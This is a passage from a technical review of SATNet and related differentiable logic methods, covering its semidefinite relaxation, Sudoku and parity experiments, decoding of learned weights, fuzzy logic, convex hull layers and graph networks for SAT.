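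*Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proves that pairwise weights can represent any rule of propositional logic, given enough auxiliary variables. This does not guarantee that training will find suitable weights. *Learning Symmetric Rules with SATNet* (Lim, Oh and Yang, 2022) reports that SATNet solved 88.1 per cent of Sudoku test boards with no auxiliary variables and 97.9 per cent with 300. But *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding too many auxiliary variables made learning fail completely on a simple digit-matching task.

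### How many dimensions the vectors need

For Sudoku, Wang, Donti and colleagues used 300 auxiliary variables, for a total of 1,030 vectors, including the truth vector. In the full semidefinite program, these vectors could need up to 1,030 dimensions. SATNet uses k = √(2n) + 1 dimensions, where n is the number of variables excluding truth, so about 46 are enough.

This works because an optimal solution in many dimensions can always be converted into an equally good one in fewer. Suppose its vectors span r dimensions. A symmetric r-by-r matrix of adjustments has r(r + 1)/2 free entries, and keeping each vector at length 1 imposes one condition per vector. If there are more free entries than conditions, some adjustment changes the inner products but none of the lengths. The objective is linear in the inner products, so it must stay constant along this adjustment. Otherwise, moving one way or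 the other would improve on the optimum. We can therefore keep adjusting until the vectors fit into fewer dimensions, and repeat until r(r + 1)/2 is no larger than the number of vectors. For 1,030 vectors, that leaves at most 44 dimensions.

So an optimal solution in 46 dimensions exists, but the updates still have to find it, and limiting the number of dimensions makes the problem non-convex. Wang, Donti and colleagues write that the updates provably reach the global optimum, but the theorem in *The Mixing method* covers only a version with a small step size and a random start, and holds for almost every weight matrix C. For the version without a step size, Wang, Chang and Kolter prove that the updates tend to move away from any non-optimal resting point, also for almost every C. They never saw the method get stuck at one.

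*Rank optimality for the Burer-Monteiro factorization* (2018) shows that it also takes close to √(2n) dimensions to rule out false optima for almost every matrix. There are exceptions even with many more dimensions. In *The Burer-Monteiro SDP method can fail even above the Barvinok-Pataki bound*, O'Carroll, Srinivas and Vijayaraghavan (2022) constructed matrices with false optima for any number of dimensions from two up to half the number of vectors. So for the Sudoku layer, some possible choices of C have false optima with 46 dimensions, and even with 515.

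The exception matters for SATNet because it could cover every matrix the Sudoku layer can learn. The layer's S has only 600 rows, so C has rank at most 600, and matrices of such low rank have measure zero among symmetric matrices with 1,030 rows. A theorem about almost every matrix could therefore fail for all of them. There is no evidence that it does, but the support for global convergence in a trained SATNet comes from experience with the method, not from the theorem.

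### The original experiments

The parity experiment used random strings of 20 or 40 bits, with 9,000 strings for training and 1,000 for testing at each length. The only feedback was whether the final answer, odd or even, was correct. Wang, Donti and colleagues chained 19 or 39 SATNet layers with the same weights. The first layer took the first two bits, and each later layer took the next bit and the rounded answer of the layer before it. The chain's test error fell to zero within 20 passes through the training data, while an LSTM, a standard network for sequences, never got below 47.6 per cent, barely better than guessing.

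Learning from a single bit of feedback through 39 layers is impressive, but the designers supplied the chain, and each layer had to learn only the XOR of two known bits, which has four cases. One row with one auxiliary variable gives an exact relaxation in this situation. The experiment therefore doesn't conflict with the failures of semidefinite programs on parity systems, which involve many unknown variables at once.

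For Sudoku, a single layer received the 729 variables and a mask marking the unknown ones. SATNet's 10,000 boards have 31 to 42 printed digits each, with an average of 36.2, according to *Casper* (2026), which still uses them. After 100 training passes, which took just under three hours on one graphics processor, SATNet solved 99.8 per cent of the training boards and 98.3 per cent of the test boards. A convolutional network, a type commonly used for images, solved 72.6 per cent of the training boards but only 0.04 per cent of the test boards. When it was also given the mask, it solved 15.1 per cent of the test boards.

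Chang and colleagues repeated the SATNet experiment with ten random starting points and averaged 97.6 per cent, so the result is reproducible.

Wang, Donti and colleagues then shuffled the 729 variables, using the same permutation for every board. SATNet again solved 98.3 per cent of test boards, and both convolutional networks solved none. They took this as evidence that SATNet learns the logical relationships between the variables and does not rely on the layout of the board.

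The test rules out reliance on layout, but SATNet's design already did. The layer has no information about which variables are neighbours, so shuffling them consistently only relabels the learning problem. Shuffling preserves every relationship between variables, including any regularity in the training boards that is not a rule of Sudoku, so a layer that had learned such a regularity would also score the same before and after.

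In the last experiment, the input was a picture of a board with handwritten digits. A convolutional network turned each cell into digit probabilities, and SATNet used these to complete the board. The combined system solved 63.2 per cent of test boards. Wang, Donti and colleagues compared this with a ceiling of 74.7 per cent, the chance of reading 36.2 digits correctly in a row at 99.2 per cent accuracy each. Chang and colleagues later found that the 63.2 per cent result depended on digit labels that had leaked into training.

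### Which guarantees survive training

The classical guarantees, such as the Goemans-Williamson ratio, assume that the clauses are known and that rounding uses a random plane. The method does well when the formulas are given. *The Mixing method* reports an average ratio of 0.978 on 525 problems from a 2016 MAXSAT competition. After training, several of the assumptions behind these results no longer hold.

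The entries of S are real numbers that nothing in training keeps at 1, −1 and 0, and Li and colleagues note that they take other values after training. A row with entries such as 0.9 and −0.3 cannot be counted as satisfied or broken, so the ratio no longer refers to a number of satisfied clauses. Li and colleagues rewrite the objective as weighted constraints that two variables be equal or different, and the argument about the worst angle still applies to these. So if the relaxed solution is optimal and the inputs are exactly true or false, random-plane rounding keeps, on average, at least 0.878 of the relaxed weight of whatever constraints the layer has learned.

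Nobody supplies the correct weights either, but the guarantee for randomized rounding depends on them. Wang, Donti and colleagues state it with the condition "Given the correct weights S".

Fixing some of the variables causes no difficulty when their values are exactly true or false. Each fixed vector is then either the truth vector v₀ or −v₀, so the problem reduces to an ordinary semidefinite program for the unknown variables. In visual Sudoku, the inputs are probabilities, and their vectors point in partly random directions. The layer then solves a problem in which the angles between all these input vectors are also fixed. Neither the convergence theorem, which lets every vector move, nor the argument for 46 dimensions covers this problem.

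The guarantee applies to rounding with random planes. At test time SATNet can draw many of them and keep the best assignment, but its trained weights don't correspond to actual clauses, so it can't compare assignments by counting the clauses they satisfy. Thresholding, a common alternative, has no comparable guarantee.

The output rule affects the Sudoku score. Li and colleagues point out that the original test made exactly one of the nine variables in each cell true, which enforced a rule of Sudoku whether or not the layer had learned it. When they trained SATNet on the same boards and applied a plain threshold to each variable, it solved 88.3 per cent of the test boards. The two scores come from separate training runs, but the ten-point difference is much larger than the variation Chang and colleagues found between runs.

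| | Classical setting | Trained SATNet layer |
|---|---|---|
| Entries of S | 1, −1 or 0 | any real numbers |
| Source of the weights | a known formula | examples |
| Fixed vectors | none except truth | every input |
| Final answer | random planes, often the best of many | usually a threshold or one choice per cell |

### Later versions of the layer

Several later systems keep the layer unchanged but alter what surrounds it. *Abstract Reasoning via Logic-guided Generation* (Yu, Mo and colleagues, 2021) uses it to complete picture puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests, after another network converts the pictures into true-or-false variables without labels for what these should mean. *Graph Reasoning Networks* (2024) classifies graphs by placing the layer after a network that summarises each graph as a vector. *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (2021) adds a training stage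 in which the system learns to recognise digits before it learns Sudoku, and a "proofreading" layer that slightly improves the results.

Lim and colleagues dropped S and trained the symmetric matrix C directly, with the same updates. Any symmetric matrix can be written as SᵀS after a large enough increase to its diagonal, and the diagonal of C does not affect the solution because every vector has length 1. Dropping S therefore removes only the limit that a small number of rows in S places on the rules.

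They then constrained C to have the symmetries of Sudoku. Swapping two digits throughout a solved board gives another solved board, and so does swapping two rows in the same band of three. With these symmetries, the weight between two variables can depend only on how their digits compare (same or different), how their rows compare (same row, different rows in the same band, or different bands), and how their columns compare in the same three ways. That leaves 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 numbers to learn, compared with about 600,000 in the original layer. This version solved 99.2 per cent of test boards.

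In another version, Lim and colleagues searched for symmetries in the weights of an ordinary SATNet after ten passes through the training data, and recovered the full set of Sudoku symmetries in all ten trials. Because this result comes from the weights rather than the score, it is more direct evidence than the shuffled boards that training picks up the structure of the game. It doesn't show that the learned rules are right, because the 18 numbers can also describe many other games with the same symmetries.

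The second task was to fill in five missing stickers of a Rubik's cube so that the cube could be solved. SATNet with 300 auxiliary variables reached only 56.5 per cent, and the version with built-in symmetries reached 66.9 per cent.

Li and colleagues also trained C directly and set its small entries to zero during training, so that they could translate the learned weights into an explicit weighted formula. An exact solver can then solve this formula without any relaxation.

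## Which losses a trained layer inherits

Semidefinite relaxations fail on some rules, and SATNet answers by solving a semidefinite relaxation. It is tempting to conclude that SATNet must fail on the same rules. The argument has three premises:

1. The layer answers by solving a semidefinite program.
2. Programs of that kind cannot express some rules, or cannot decide them.
3. Training cannot change this.

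If all three premises were true, we could predict where a trained layer fails without testing it. The parity experiment by Wang, Donti and colleagues casts doubt on the argument, but each layer only had to combine two known bits, so the experiment doesn't show which premise is wrong.

### Checking that the layer solved its program

SATNet's updates usually reach the optimum of its program, though no theorem guarantees this for every set of weights. When the inputs are exactly true or false, we can check whether any single answer is optimal. We first merge the fixed vectors into the truth vector, which leaves a smaller weight matrix C. Once the updates have settled, for each i we sum all the vectors weighted by row i of C, take the inner product of that sum with vector i, and subtract the result from the i-th diagonal entry of C. The solution is globally optimal exactly when the resulting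 matrix has no negative eigenvalue, a criterion given by O'Carroll and colleagues. For the Sudoku layer this matrix has fewer than 1,030 rows, so the check is quick.

If an answer passes this check and is still wrong, the error must come from the learned rules, the relaxation or the rounding, not from the updates.

### What a clause scores

SATNet scores a clause by the squared length of its row's signed sum, and lower is better. For a true-or-false assignment that makes t of the clause's n literals true, the squared length is (2t − n − 1)², which gives these scores:

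| True literals | Two-literal clause | Three-literal clause | Four-literal clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | | | 9 |

As with the quadratic penalty, the satisfying assignments of a two-literal clause all score the same, and the violating assignment scores worst. With three or four literals, the violating assignment still scores worst, but the satisfying assignments' scores differ. Wang, Chang and Kolter note that their score matches the Goemans-Williamson relaxation for two-literal clauses but is only an upper bound in general.

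A three-literal clause in effect requires exactly two true literals. Suppose a layer contains only the clause (a or b or c), and the input makes a true and b false. The clause is already satisfied, so c could be true or false. But the vectors for a and b cancel, leaving −v₀ in the sum, and the update sets c to true. If a and b are both true, the update sets c to false.

In a 4×4 Sudoku, each cell has a four-literal clause requiring it to hold at least one of the digits 1 to 4. A correctly filled cell makes exactly one literal true and scores 9, while a cell with two digits gets a better score of 1. The clause is meant to prevent empty cells, but it also favours a second digit, which only the clauses against clashes discourage.

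### Parity is lost before the relaxation

For parity, the unequal scores cancel the rule completely. The rule that c is the exclusive or of a and b takes four clauses:

(a or b or not c), (a or not b or c), (not a or b or c), (not a or not b or not c)

If all three variables are false, the rule holds. Three of the clauses have one true literal and the last has three, so each scores 4 and the total is 16. If only c is true, the rule is broken. The first clause has no true literal and scores 16, but each of the others has two and scores 0, so the total is still 16. The total is 16 for all eight assignments, four of which satisfy the rule and four of which break it.

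These totals follow directly from the clause scores. Li and colleagues state the result in terms of the weights, where C becomes 4 times the identity matrix. Its diagonal only adds a constant and its other entries are zero, so the total is 16 for any unit vectors, including those that don't represent true or false.

Every unknown variable then has a weighted sum of zero, and the update does not change its random starting vector. The layer's output for c therefore does not depend on a or b. *The Mixing method* assumes that these sums stay away from zero when it proves that the updates without a step size converge. It reports that the problem never came up in practice, but four ordinary clauses are enough to produce it.

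SATNet fails here because of how the clauses were written down. Convexity isn't the cause, since an exact solver that tried all eight assignments would find the same tie. This also isn't the parity failure that the integrality gaps describe, because the standard relaxation, the basic SDP, solves this problem. It represents three-literal clauses exactly and determines c once a and b are known.

Li and colleagues recovered the rule by converting it into a MAX-2SAT formula, whose clauses have at most two literals, and putting the corresponding weights directly into C. SATNet then solved parity perfectly. They used the same conversion, with extra variables where needed, to prove that pairwise weights can represent any propositional rule. Programs that use each clause of the original formula as a row still cannot express some rules.

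### True rules that solve half the puzzles

Li and colleagues also tested written rules on 4×4 Sudoku. They generated all 85,632 puzzles that have a unique solution and no unnecessary printed digits, and kept a tenth for testing. SATNet solved only 53.95 per cent of the test puzzles when they put the true rules into S, compared with 99.89 per cent when it used weights learned from examples.

They take this as a sign that S is a poor way to represent the rules. The clause scores also suggest this, since every cell clause scores better with a second digit. But this alone need not produce a wrong answer. The plainest formula for the 4×4 grid has one four-literal clause per cell and a two-literal clause against each possible clash. Under this formula, adding a second digit to a cell in a solved grid lowers that cell's score by 8. The same digit already appears elsewhere in the row and elsewhere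 in the column, so the addition also breaks at least two clauses, each of which raises the total score by 8. Extending this count to all true-or-false assignments shows that the solved grid has the lowest score.

An exact solver that minimised SATNet's own score would therefore solve every puzzle written this way. If the 320 clauses that Li and colleagues used behave similarly, most of the damage in their experiment happened later, when the layer relaxed the problem, updated the vectors and applied a threshold. In the parity case, by contrast, the layer had nothing left to relax.

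Written rules can still be useful in such a layer if its first relaxed solution is not the final answer. *On the Dataless Training of Neural Networks* (2025) describes DiffSAT, a 2024 method that takes a known formula and needs no examples. It starts from a semidefinite approximation, then searches for a satisfying assignment by repeated forward and backward passes through a MAXSAT layer. According to the survey, DiffSAT did better than existing learned solvers and also worked on large formulas.

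### Reading the learned weights

If learned weights work better than the true rules, it would help to know what they encode. Li and colleagues first tried to turn the learned S back into clauses by rounding its entries to 1, −1 and 0. They tried every possible cut-off and gave each resulting formula to an exact solver, which could not solve any test puzzle with any of them.

Rounding fails partly because many different matrices S describe the same layer. Take the clauses (x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or not x₂), which together require x₁ to be true. With columns for x₁, x₂ and truth, their rows are

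(1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1)

Replacing these rows with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, gives

(√2, 0, −√2) and (0, √2, 0)

The total score is the same as before for any vectors, so C and the layer's answers don't change. The second new row has a constant length and expresses no rule, but rounding turns it into the clause "x₂". Nothing in training favors the readable version of S over the others.

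C doesn't have this ambiguity. Li and colleagues read its entries as the equal-or-different constraints described earlier, and call this reading "maximum equality". For example, the clause (a or b) becomes a reward of w if a equals truth, another reward of w if b equals truth, and a penalty of w if a and b are equal. The total is w for each of the three satisfying assignments and −w when a and b are false.

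Writing the trained layer as an ordinary weighted formula takes one new variable and three clauses for each pair of variables with a nonzero weight. The 4×4 example that Li and colleagues print has 1,057 variables and 2,977 clauses, compared with 64 variables and 320 clauses for the rules as a person would write them. Nobody could check such a formula by reading it, but an exact solver using it solved every test puzzle. Li and colleagues also confirmed that the decoded rules give the right answer to every 4×4 puzzle with a unique solution.

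| Rules | Solver | 4×4 test puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| True rules written into S | SATNet | 53.95% |
| Learned weights | SATNet | 99.89% |
| Learned S, rounded to clauses | exact | 0% |
| Learned C, decoded | exact | 100% |

The printed example has no auxiliary variables, so four-literal clauses can't be essential to Sudoku. Pairwise weights can describe the game instead, by giving one point for each digit placed and subtracting two for each clash. The best score then comes from placing as many digits as possible without a clash, which means completing the grid.

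Li and colleagues trained C directly in one version of SATNet, which solved 99.90 per cent of the 4×4 test puzzles. When they added weights for the rule that a cell cannot hold more than one digit, it solved them all. An exact solver using the learned rules had already solved every test puzzle without this addition, so those rules were sufficient for these puzzles and the added rule only helped the layer find the answers. Rewriting a formula can weaken its relaxation without changing its solutions, but here adding a redundant rule strengthened it.

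### Wrong rules and poor solving

A layer can give a wrong answer because it learned the wrong rules, or because it learned the right ones but failed to find the best assignment. We can distinguish these cases by scoring the wrong answer and the correct one under the learned weights. If the correct answer scores better, the layer failed to find a better assignment under its own rules. If the wrong answer scores better, the learned rules are wrong.

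Li and colleagues' SATNet solved 88.3 per cent of the 9×9 Sudoku test boards. For each board it got wrong, they compared the scores of the wrong grid and the right one, keeping the auxiliary variables at their values from the failed answer. The right grid always scored strictly better.

The test is fair even though it took the auxiliary values from the wrong answer, because choosing the best auxiliary values for the right grid could only increase that grid's lead. So in each of the roughly 117 failures, SATNet did not return the best assignment under its learned weights.

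But this does not prove that the learned rules are correct. Some third grid might score better under them than both the wrong answer and the right one, and then an exact solver would also return a wrong grid. The same could be true of the boards that SATNet solved, because nobody compared the correct grid with every alternative. Li and colleagues tried to check the full set of rules, but the decoded formula had hundreds of thousands of clauses, and after several hours neither of their two solvers had verified it or found a counterexample.

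The comparison also does not show which part of the solving went wrong. The updates may have stopped short of the relaxed optimum, the relaxed optimum may not have corresponded to any assignment, or the threshold may have rounded it badly. The eigenvalue check would identify cases where the updates stopped short.

Defresne and colleagues avoid the problem by using no relaxation at test time. Their network learns a cost for each pair of values that two variables can take, and an exact solver then finds the assignment with the lowest total cost. The system solved every puzzle in a set of hard Sudokus, even when trained on few examples. Because the solver is exact, any mistake would have had to come from the learned costs.

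*Position* (2026) argues more generally that learned constraint solvers have a "Certification Gap". Conventional solvers return a grid only if it provably satisfies every constraint, and a fast one solves a Sudoku in about 2.7 microseconds, but they can't take images or ordinary language as input. Attaching an exact solver to learned rules closes only part of the gap, because the solver can guarantee that its answer is the best one under those rules but not that the rules are those of Sudoku.

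### How training gets around a limit

A trained layer only needs weights that produce the right outputs. It doesn't have to contain the rules as we would write them, and a relaxation may handle a consequence of those rules much more easily than the rules themselves. Training may therefore change what the program can decide.

The four parity equations from the section on integrality gaps show how this can happen. Let the right-hand sides be inputs r, s and t, and let the layer have to predict g:

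a + b + c = r

a + d + e = s

b + d + f = t

c + e + f = g

Adding the four equations modulo 2 gives g = r + s + t. Suppose r, s and t are known and a to f are not. Their basic SDP can't determine g, because the orthogonal vectors described earlier give both values of g a perfect score.

But a layer that has to predict only g could learn g = r + s + t instead. This takes two exclusive-or steps, which SATNet can represent with two rows and three auxiliary variables. All the inputs are known, so the relaxed solution is exact at each step. The program is still semidefinite, and the basic SDP still can't decide the original equations, but the trained layer never has to solve them.

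Training can find exact rules for small steps like these. Li and colleagues trained SATNet on parity, on adding two binary numbers of up to 30 digits, and on counting how often a symbol appears in a string, modulo 2, 4, 8 or 16. SATNet solved every test case. They then decoded the rules from its weights and found that they matched the true rules on every valid partial input.

However, training sometimes fails to learn any rules, and this can be hard to distinguish from a limit of the relaxation. Lim and colleagues trained SATNet to fill in three missing stickers on a Rubik's cube and then tested it with five missing. In three of five runs it learned nothing and scored 0 per cent, while in the other two it learned correct rules. The relaxation can't have ruled out success in the three failed runs, because all five used the same architecture and the same kind of relaxation. It would still be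 natural to suspect an inherited failure in this task, because whether a cube can be solved depends partly on sums modulo 2 and 3.

Auxiliary variables don't reliably help training either. On the cube task with five missing stickers in both training and testing, SATNet did almost as well without them (55.7 per cent) as with 300. Lim and colleagues think both versions overfitted.

A model can fail to learn some rules in training even when no relaxation is involved. A standard training objective, the pseudo-likelihood, rewards a model for giving a high probability to each variable's correct value when all the other values are known. Defresne and colleagues found that it may fail to learn constraints, so they introduced a modified version. In Sudoku, for example, when every other cell is filled, a wrong digit clashes with one cell in its row and another in its column. Once the model has learned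 to use the row to rule out the digit, it gains little from learning the column rule. The missing column rule would matter only in a puzzle where the clashing cell in the row was still blank.

### What carries over to new inputs

Training can also make the relaxation itself work better. Meshi, Mahdavi and colleagues (2015), in *Train and Test Tightness of LP Relaxations in Structured Prediction*, studied models that predict several linked labels at once by maximising a learned score, with a linear relaxation in place of the exact maximisation. For each training example, they split the relaxed optimum's lead over the correct labels into two parts:

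relaxed optimum − score of correct labels = (relaxed optimum − true optimum) + (true optimum − score of correct labels)

Neither part can be negative, and the first is the integrality gap. Training on the relaxed problem reduces the total, so it tends to reduce the gap as well. Training with an exact solver reduces only the second part, so the gap can grow. Meshi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a yeast data set, in which 99.57 per cent of relaxed solutions were whole-number solutions after relaxed training, compared with 17.7 per cent after exact training.

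The gap can be small even when the rules are wrong. When Meshi and colleagues trained a model on random labels, the relaxation was tight on every training example, though the predictions were poor. Relaxed training can also leave a gap. In a case they constructed with two training examples, the score rewards three variables for differing from one another, as in the largest cut of a triangle. Relaxed training produces weights that label both examples correctly under exact maximisation, but on one of them the relaxed optimum is 3 and the true optimum is 2.

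SATNet's training objective compares outputs rather than scores, so this bound on the gap doesn't apply to it directly. Training has a similar effect, though, because any output strictly between 0 and 1 adds to the training error, which pushes the output vectors onto the line through the truth vector. If the auxiliary vectors also end up on that line, the relaxed solution is an actual assignment, and if the updates reached the optimum, it is the best one under the learned weights. But the training error ignores auxiliary variables, and if their vectors stay off the line, SATNet may answer correctly on an input where an exact solver with the same weights would not. This evidently didn't happen on the 4×4 test puzzles, since the exact solver got them all right.

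Meshi and colleagues also proved that tightness carries over to new inputs from the same distribution. If the relaxation is tight by some margin on most training examples, it is probably tight on most new ones. The guarantee is loose because, with 9,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, one error term alone allows a difference of 5.7 percentage points, and another grows with the size of the model. Testing on 1,000 new puzzles gives a more precise estimate of how often the relaxation is tight. The proof relies on a linear program's feasible set having finitely many corners. Meshi and colleagues say it is less clear how to extend the result to semidefinite programs, whose feasible sets have curved boundaries.

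None of this covers inputs from a different distribution. Suppose r, s and t are all 0 in every training example of the parity equations. Then g is always 0 too, and a single weight that pushes g away from the truth vector gives perfect results in training and on any test set drawn the same way. But the layer is wrong whenever exactly one of r, s and t is 1.

The inheritance argument holds only for particular weights. A layer inherits the failure of the basic SDP if it stores the four equations as written, but not if it stores g = r + s + t. The architecture and many training sets allow either. To know which limits a trained layer has, we have to examine its learned weights or test it on inputs where the two kinds of layer would answer differently.

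## Fuzzy logic, convex hulls and graph networks as relaxed reasoners

SATNet is one way to put softened logic into a neural network. Other methods drop the vectors, the convex problem, or the soft values. They are given their rules instead of learning them, so any errors come from how they represent and solve those rules.

### Fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and turns "and" and "or" into arithmetic. Two versions are common in machine learning, and in both, "not x" is 1 − x.

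| | x and y | x or y |
|---|---|---|
| Product | xy | x + y − xy |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, x + y − 1) | min(1, x + y) |

The product and Łukasiewicz versions of "or" both agree with ordinary logic when x and y are 0 or 1. When x and y are both 0.5, "x or y" is true to degree 0.75 in the product version and 1 in the Łukasiewicz version. Under Łukasiewicz, a network therefore satisfies the clause completely even if it is maximally uncertain about both variables.

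Any convex version must allow this. Maximising a score is a convex problem if the score is concave, which means that its value halfway between two points is never below the average of its values at those points. The assignments (1, 0) and (0, 1) both satisfy the clause and score 1, so a concave score must be at least 1 halfway between them, at (0.5, 0.5). The product "or" is 0.75 there, so it isn't concave.

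Goemans and Williamson's linear relaxation uses the Łukasiewicz "or" to score each clause. *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2015) shows that we get the same relaxation by giving each clause its own probability distribution and requiring these distributions to agree only on single variables. Removing the vectors from the basic SDP also gives this relaxation.

The Łukasiewicz "and" is not concave, but it can be replaced by the minimum of the two truth values, which is concave. *On a Convex Logic Fragment for Learning and Reasoning* (2018) shows that any set of propositional rules can be translated into convex constraints in a suitable fragment of Łukasiewicz logic, and that these constraints are equivalent to linear ones.

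Fuzzy logic can also give different scores to formulas that mean the same thing. When P is 0.5, "P and P" is 0.25 in the product version and 0 in the Łukasiewicz version. Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar (2021), in *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks*, measured such losses by averaging the truth value of a logical law over all values of its variables. "P or not P" averages 1 under Łukasiewicz and 0.83 under the product. The law that P is equivalent to "P and P" averages 0.75 under Łukasiewicz and 0.50 under the product version they recommend.

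Medina Grespan and colleagues found that Łukasiewicz logic preserved more of the laws they tested but trained worse. They trained networks to predict the last digit of the sum or product of two handwritten digits, using labels for single digits and a rule linking the digits to the answer. With 25,000 labelled digits, two product versions that differ only in how they treat "if" averaged 91.8 and 90.1 per cent accuracy, while Łukasiewicz averaged 82.3 per cent. This is probably partly because of how Łukasiewicz logic joins many statements. If 100 statements are each true to degree 0.98, their Łukasiewicz conjunction is 0 and stays 0 after any small change, so the gradient vanishes. Their product is 0.13 and still changes when the truth value of any one statement changes.

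The product version also has a clear meaning for values between 0 and 1. If we set each variable to true independently, with probability equal to its value, then the product score of a clause on different variables is the probability that the clause holds. The sum of the clause scores is the expected number of satisfied clauses. This can't exceed the most clauses that any true/false assignment satisfies, so there is no integrality gap. But the sum isn't concave, and gradient methods can get stuck before they reach its maximum.

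This meaning is lost when statements share variables. "P and not P" has a value of 0.25 when P is 0.5, although it can never be true. Some methods use operators whose error is always in a known direction. *Differentiable Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2025) uses the product for "and" and the larger of two values for "or" to estimate whether one variable can influence another in an uncertain causal graph. The result is a lower bound on the expected truth, even though paths through the graph share edges and so are not independent.

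### Convex hulls

The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it, so no convex relaxation can be tighter. Pal and Li (2026), in *DisjunctiveNet*, use convex hulls in a layer that replaces a network's output with the nearest output that obeys a set of rules. Each rule is a choice between alternatives, and each alternative is a set of linear inequalities Aⱼy ≤ bⱼ. The layer describes the hull by splitting y into one part yⱼ for each alternative, with a weight λⱼ:

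Aⱼyⱼ ≤ λⱼbⱼ for every j

y = the sum of the yⱼ, where the λⱼ are at least 0 and add up to 1

If one weight is 1, y satisfies that alternative. Other weights give blends, which may satisfy none.

In an example from Pal and Li, y lies between 0 and 10 and the rule is "y ≤ 3 or y ≥ 7". The hull of the permitted values is the whole interval from 0 to 10, so an output of 4.5 would pass unchanged. To prevent this, the layer pairs each permitted value with its distance from 4.5 before taking the hull. The distance is 1.5 for 3 and 2.5 for 7. Blending the two values to get 4.5 also blends their distances, giving 1.875, so the smallest distance is still at 3, which obeys the rule.

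The layer's answer satisfies every rule exactly if the hull covers all the rules together, some output can satisfy them all, and the solver returns a corner of the feasible set. The last condition matters when there are ties. If the network outputs 5, then 3 and 7 are equally close, so every blend of them is also optimal, including 5 itself. The simplex algorithm always returns a corner, but interior-point methods need an extra step to do so.

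A single hull for all the rules has to cover every combination of one alternative from each rule. Ten two-way rules give 1,024 combinations, and the linear program in Pal and Li's test had 7,174 variables and took 0.92 seconds. Using a separate hull for each rule needed only 143 variables and 0.008 seconds, but it loses the guarantee. On a simulated cooling system, the full hull satisfied every active rule, even in hotter and more humid conditions than in training, but the separate hulls violated some.

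The full hull is impractical to compute for Sudoku. Filling 51 blank cells with any of nine digits gives about 5 × 10⁴⁸ combinations. When the puzzle has a single solution, the hull of its solutions is that point, so finding the tightest relaxation means solving the puzzle.

### Message passing as a semidefinite solver

A graph neural network keeps a vector for each node of a graph and repeatedly updates it using the vectors of neighbouring nodes, which is called message passing. The same weights can be applied to graphs of any size. For SAT, the nodes are usually literals and clauses, and edges link each clause to its literals.

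Yau, Karalias and colleagues, in *Are Graph Neural Networks Optimal Approximation Algorithms?*, observed that gradient descent on a semidefinite relaxation already has this form. For the largest cut, one step is

vᵢ ← vᵢ − η × (the sum of the neighbouring vectors)

where η is the step size, and the result is rescaled to length 1. Their network, OptGNN, replaces this fixed combination with trainable matrices, and one setting of the matrices gives back gradient descent. They extended the construction to any CSP and proved that message passing can solve the basic SDP, the relaxation in Raghavendra's optimality theorem, to any chosen accuracy.

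However, their result shows only that suitable weights exist, for a network with far more layers than anyone could train. The number of layers grows as Φ⁴/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error and Φ is roughly the number of constraints times the number of value combinations in each. For 430 three-literal clauses and an error of 0.1, that is about 10¹⁸ layers, ignoring constants. Yau and colleagues also prove that, with enough training examples, the network will perform about as well on new instances from the same distribution as it did in training, but this doesn't show that training finds good weights. The guarantee covers solving the relaxation but not the rounding step, which OptGNN does with random planes.

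The networks they trained use shorter vectors, for which the relaxed problem is NP-hard, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. The networks still work better than the relaxation. On random formulas with 100 variables and 400 three-literal clauses, Yau and colleagues report that OptGNN left 4.46 clauses unsatisfied on average, against 12.38 for Wang and Kolter's semidefinite solver. So OptGNN satisfies almost 99 per cent of the clauses but rarely the whole formula. WalkSAT, a simple search that flips one variable at a time, left 0.94 clauses unsatisfied in about the same time as OptGNN.

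Like a convex relaxation, OptGNN also provides a proven upper bound on the best score, computed from its vectors. On graphs with 1,000 edges, computing this bound took 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for a semidefinite solver, and the two bounds differed by about 20.

### What trained SAT networks are doing

Other researchers have asked whether networks find such an algorithm without being built for it. NeuroSAT, a graph network from 2019, learned only from whether each training formula was satisfiable. In *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*, Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota (2024) ran a simplified NeuroSAT on several hundred formulas with two-literal clauses and computed the semidefinite score of its vectors after each round of message passing. The score rose as the network ran. On satisfiable formulas, the vectors also gathered into two clusters,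 one for true literals and one for false.

Hůla and colleagues also found that NeuroSAT resembles belief propagation, an older algorithm that passes messages between variables and clauses to estimate how likely each variable is to be true. Practitioners often fix the variables with the most extreme estimates and run the algorithm again. The team did the same with NeuroSAT's vectors and also tried 16 random starting points. Together these changes raised the share of 9×9 Sudokus solved from 17.5 to 51.5 per cent.

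This is weak evidence that the network solves a semidefinite program, because almost any method that gradually satisfies more clauses would raise the same score. Hůla and colleagues say the precise mechanism is still unknown. Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* that whatever these networks optimise is not convex, because they can get stuck in local optima.

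The later paper also shows that a network's success on large formulas depends heavily on its training. A network trained on formulas with up to 40 variables solved 79 per cent of satisfiable formulas with 40 variables, but 17 per cent of those with 200 and 3 per cent of those with 400. The same architecture, trained on formulas with up to 100 variables, solved 36.5 per cent of those with 400, so the architecture could represent a better method than the first network learned.

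### Formulas that message passing cannot tell apart

Some failures do come from the architecture. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (Peltonen and Wattenhofer, 2026) gives two formulas, each with three variables. Both require x₁ = x₃ and x₁ ≠ x₂. One also requires x₂ ≠ x₃ and is satisfiable, while the other also requires x₂ = x₃ and is contradictory. Each requirement takes two clauses, so each formula has six.

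In both formulas, every clause has two literals and every literal appears in two clauses. If all literals start with the same vector, and all clauses do too, then all literals receive the same messages in every round, as do all clauses, and the vectors within each group stay identical. The network therefore gives the same output for both formulas. It also can't solve the satisfiable one, because it treats x₁ and "not x₁" alike.

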